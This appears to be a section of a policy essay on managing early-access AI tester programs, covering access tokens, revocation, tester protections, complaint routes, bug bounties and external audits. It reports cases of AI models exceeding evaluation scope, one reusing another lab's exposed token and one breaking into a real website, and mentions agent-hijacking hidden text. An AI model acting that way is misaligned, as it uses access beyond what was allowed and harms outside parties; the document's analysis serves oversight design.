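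The same issue will soon arise with outside auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company will apparently choose its own auditor, and the reported commitments don't specify what the auditors may publish.

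### How to issue and withdraw access

Testers should get only as much access as their job requires. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish several levels, from an early model without safeguards to the finished product with all of them. Testing the early model can reveal new dangers, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is released. OpenAI gives some assessors models without safeguards, under strict security, to measure what malicious users could do with them. The artists did not need that level of access, and their leak would have been more dangerous if they had had it.

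Each tester should also have a personal token with an expiry date and a usage limit. The artists in the program averaged about six requests a day, based on OpenAI's totals. If the protesters' count of 217 videos is right and all of them went through one account, that account had more than a month of average use in three hours. An automatic alert could have caught this early. But the limit would have to be generous, because an artist may need hundreds of attempts to get one good clip, and blocking every burst of activity would mostly block the keenest testers.

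When a tester shares access, revoking that one token is the fairest response because it cuts off the public page without affecting other testers. But a group with several members can switch to another token, and the company may not know at first whose access is in use. Suspending everyone avoids both problems and gives the company time to investigate, which may be why OpenAI did it. However, the suspension mostly affected artists who had not protested, some of whom may have been mid-project. It also gave them a reason to resent the protesters and showed them that they could lose the tool through no fault of their own.

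A better plan would be to revoke the shared token first and pause the whole program only if a second shared token appeared. The pause should have a stated end date, which OpenAI's lacked, and testers who confirm their identity and their terms should regain access before that date.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why testers need clear limits even when nobody is protesting. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of two outside cybersecurity evaluations. At the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluators had deliberately given the models internet access but had not specified how they could use it. One model reused another lab's exposed access token and registered accounts with outside services. At the security company Irregular, a faulty setup connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that had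 the same name as the fictional target.

Once it noticed the problem, the institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular also paused its evaluations. OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles credentials, decides when to stop a test and notifies people of incidents. Any access policy could sensibly cover these topics, though OpenAI drew them up for dangerous cyber tests rather than creative programs.

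Testers also need protection from the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that AI developers' terms of service let the companies close researchers' accounts without justification or appeal, and argued that this discourages legitimate research. Early testers are even more exposed because they have no public version to use if they are removed. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for removal, require the company to give a reason, and let the tester appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Trouble is likely if testers start asking one another whether they will lose access over a critical post.

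### Where complaints go

The artists complained publicly, and the available accounts do not show whether they had first raised their complaints with anyone at OpenAI. The company has formal channels for reporting flaws, including a bug bounty. According to Stanford CRFM's report, the bounty requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure. In return, OpenAI promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Stanford CRFM found it unclear whether that promise covers problems with a model's behavior as well as security holes.

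In March, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety and abuse risks. It covers cases such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. Neither bounty would help a tester with a complaint about pay, credit or a blocked clip.

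Those complaints need a separate route. A program manager is the cheapest choice and can fix small problems within a day, but may also be the person the tester is complaining about. An outside ombudsperson costs more and is slower, but testers have better reason to trust the result. Representatives elected by the testers would cost little, and in the Sora program they could have told OpenAI how widely the other artists shared the protesters' views. Whichever route the company chooses, it should set a deadline for replies and publish a yearly count of complaints.

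An organizer should worry if it receives no complaints. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about red-teaming events whose organizers called them safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. People may not use a service because they don't know about it or don't trust it. Testers may avoid a complaints address for the same reasons, especially if it is run by the company that controls their access.

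A good complaints process might have resolved the artists' grievances about pay and approval, but it could not have satisfied those who thought the whole program was art-washing or who wanted video models to be open source. Testers with such basic objections need to be able to leave and explain why in public, which they can do only if their agreement lets them discuss its terms.
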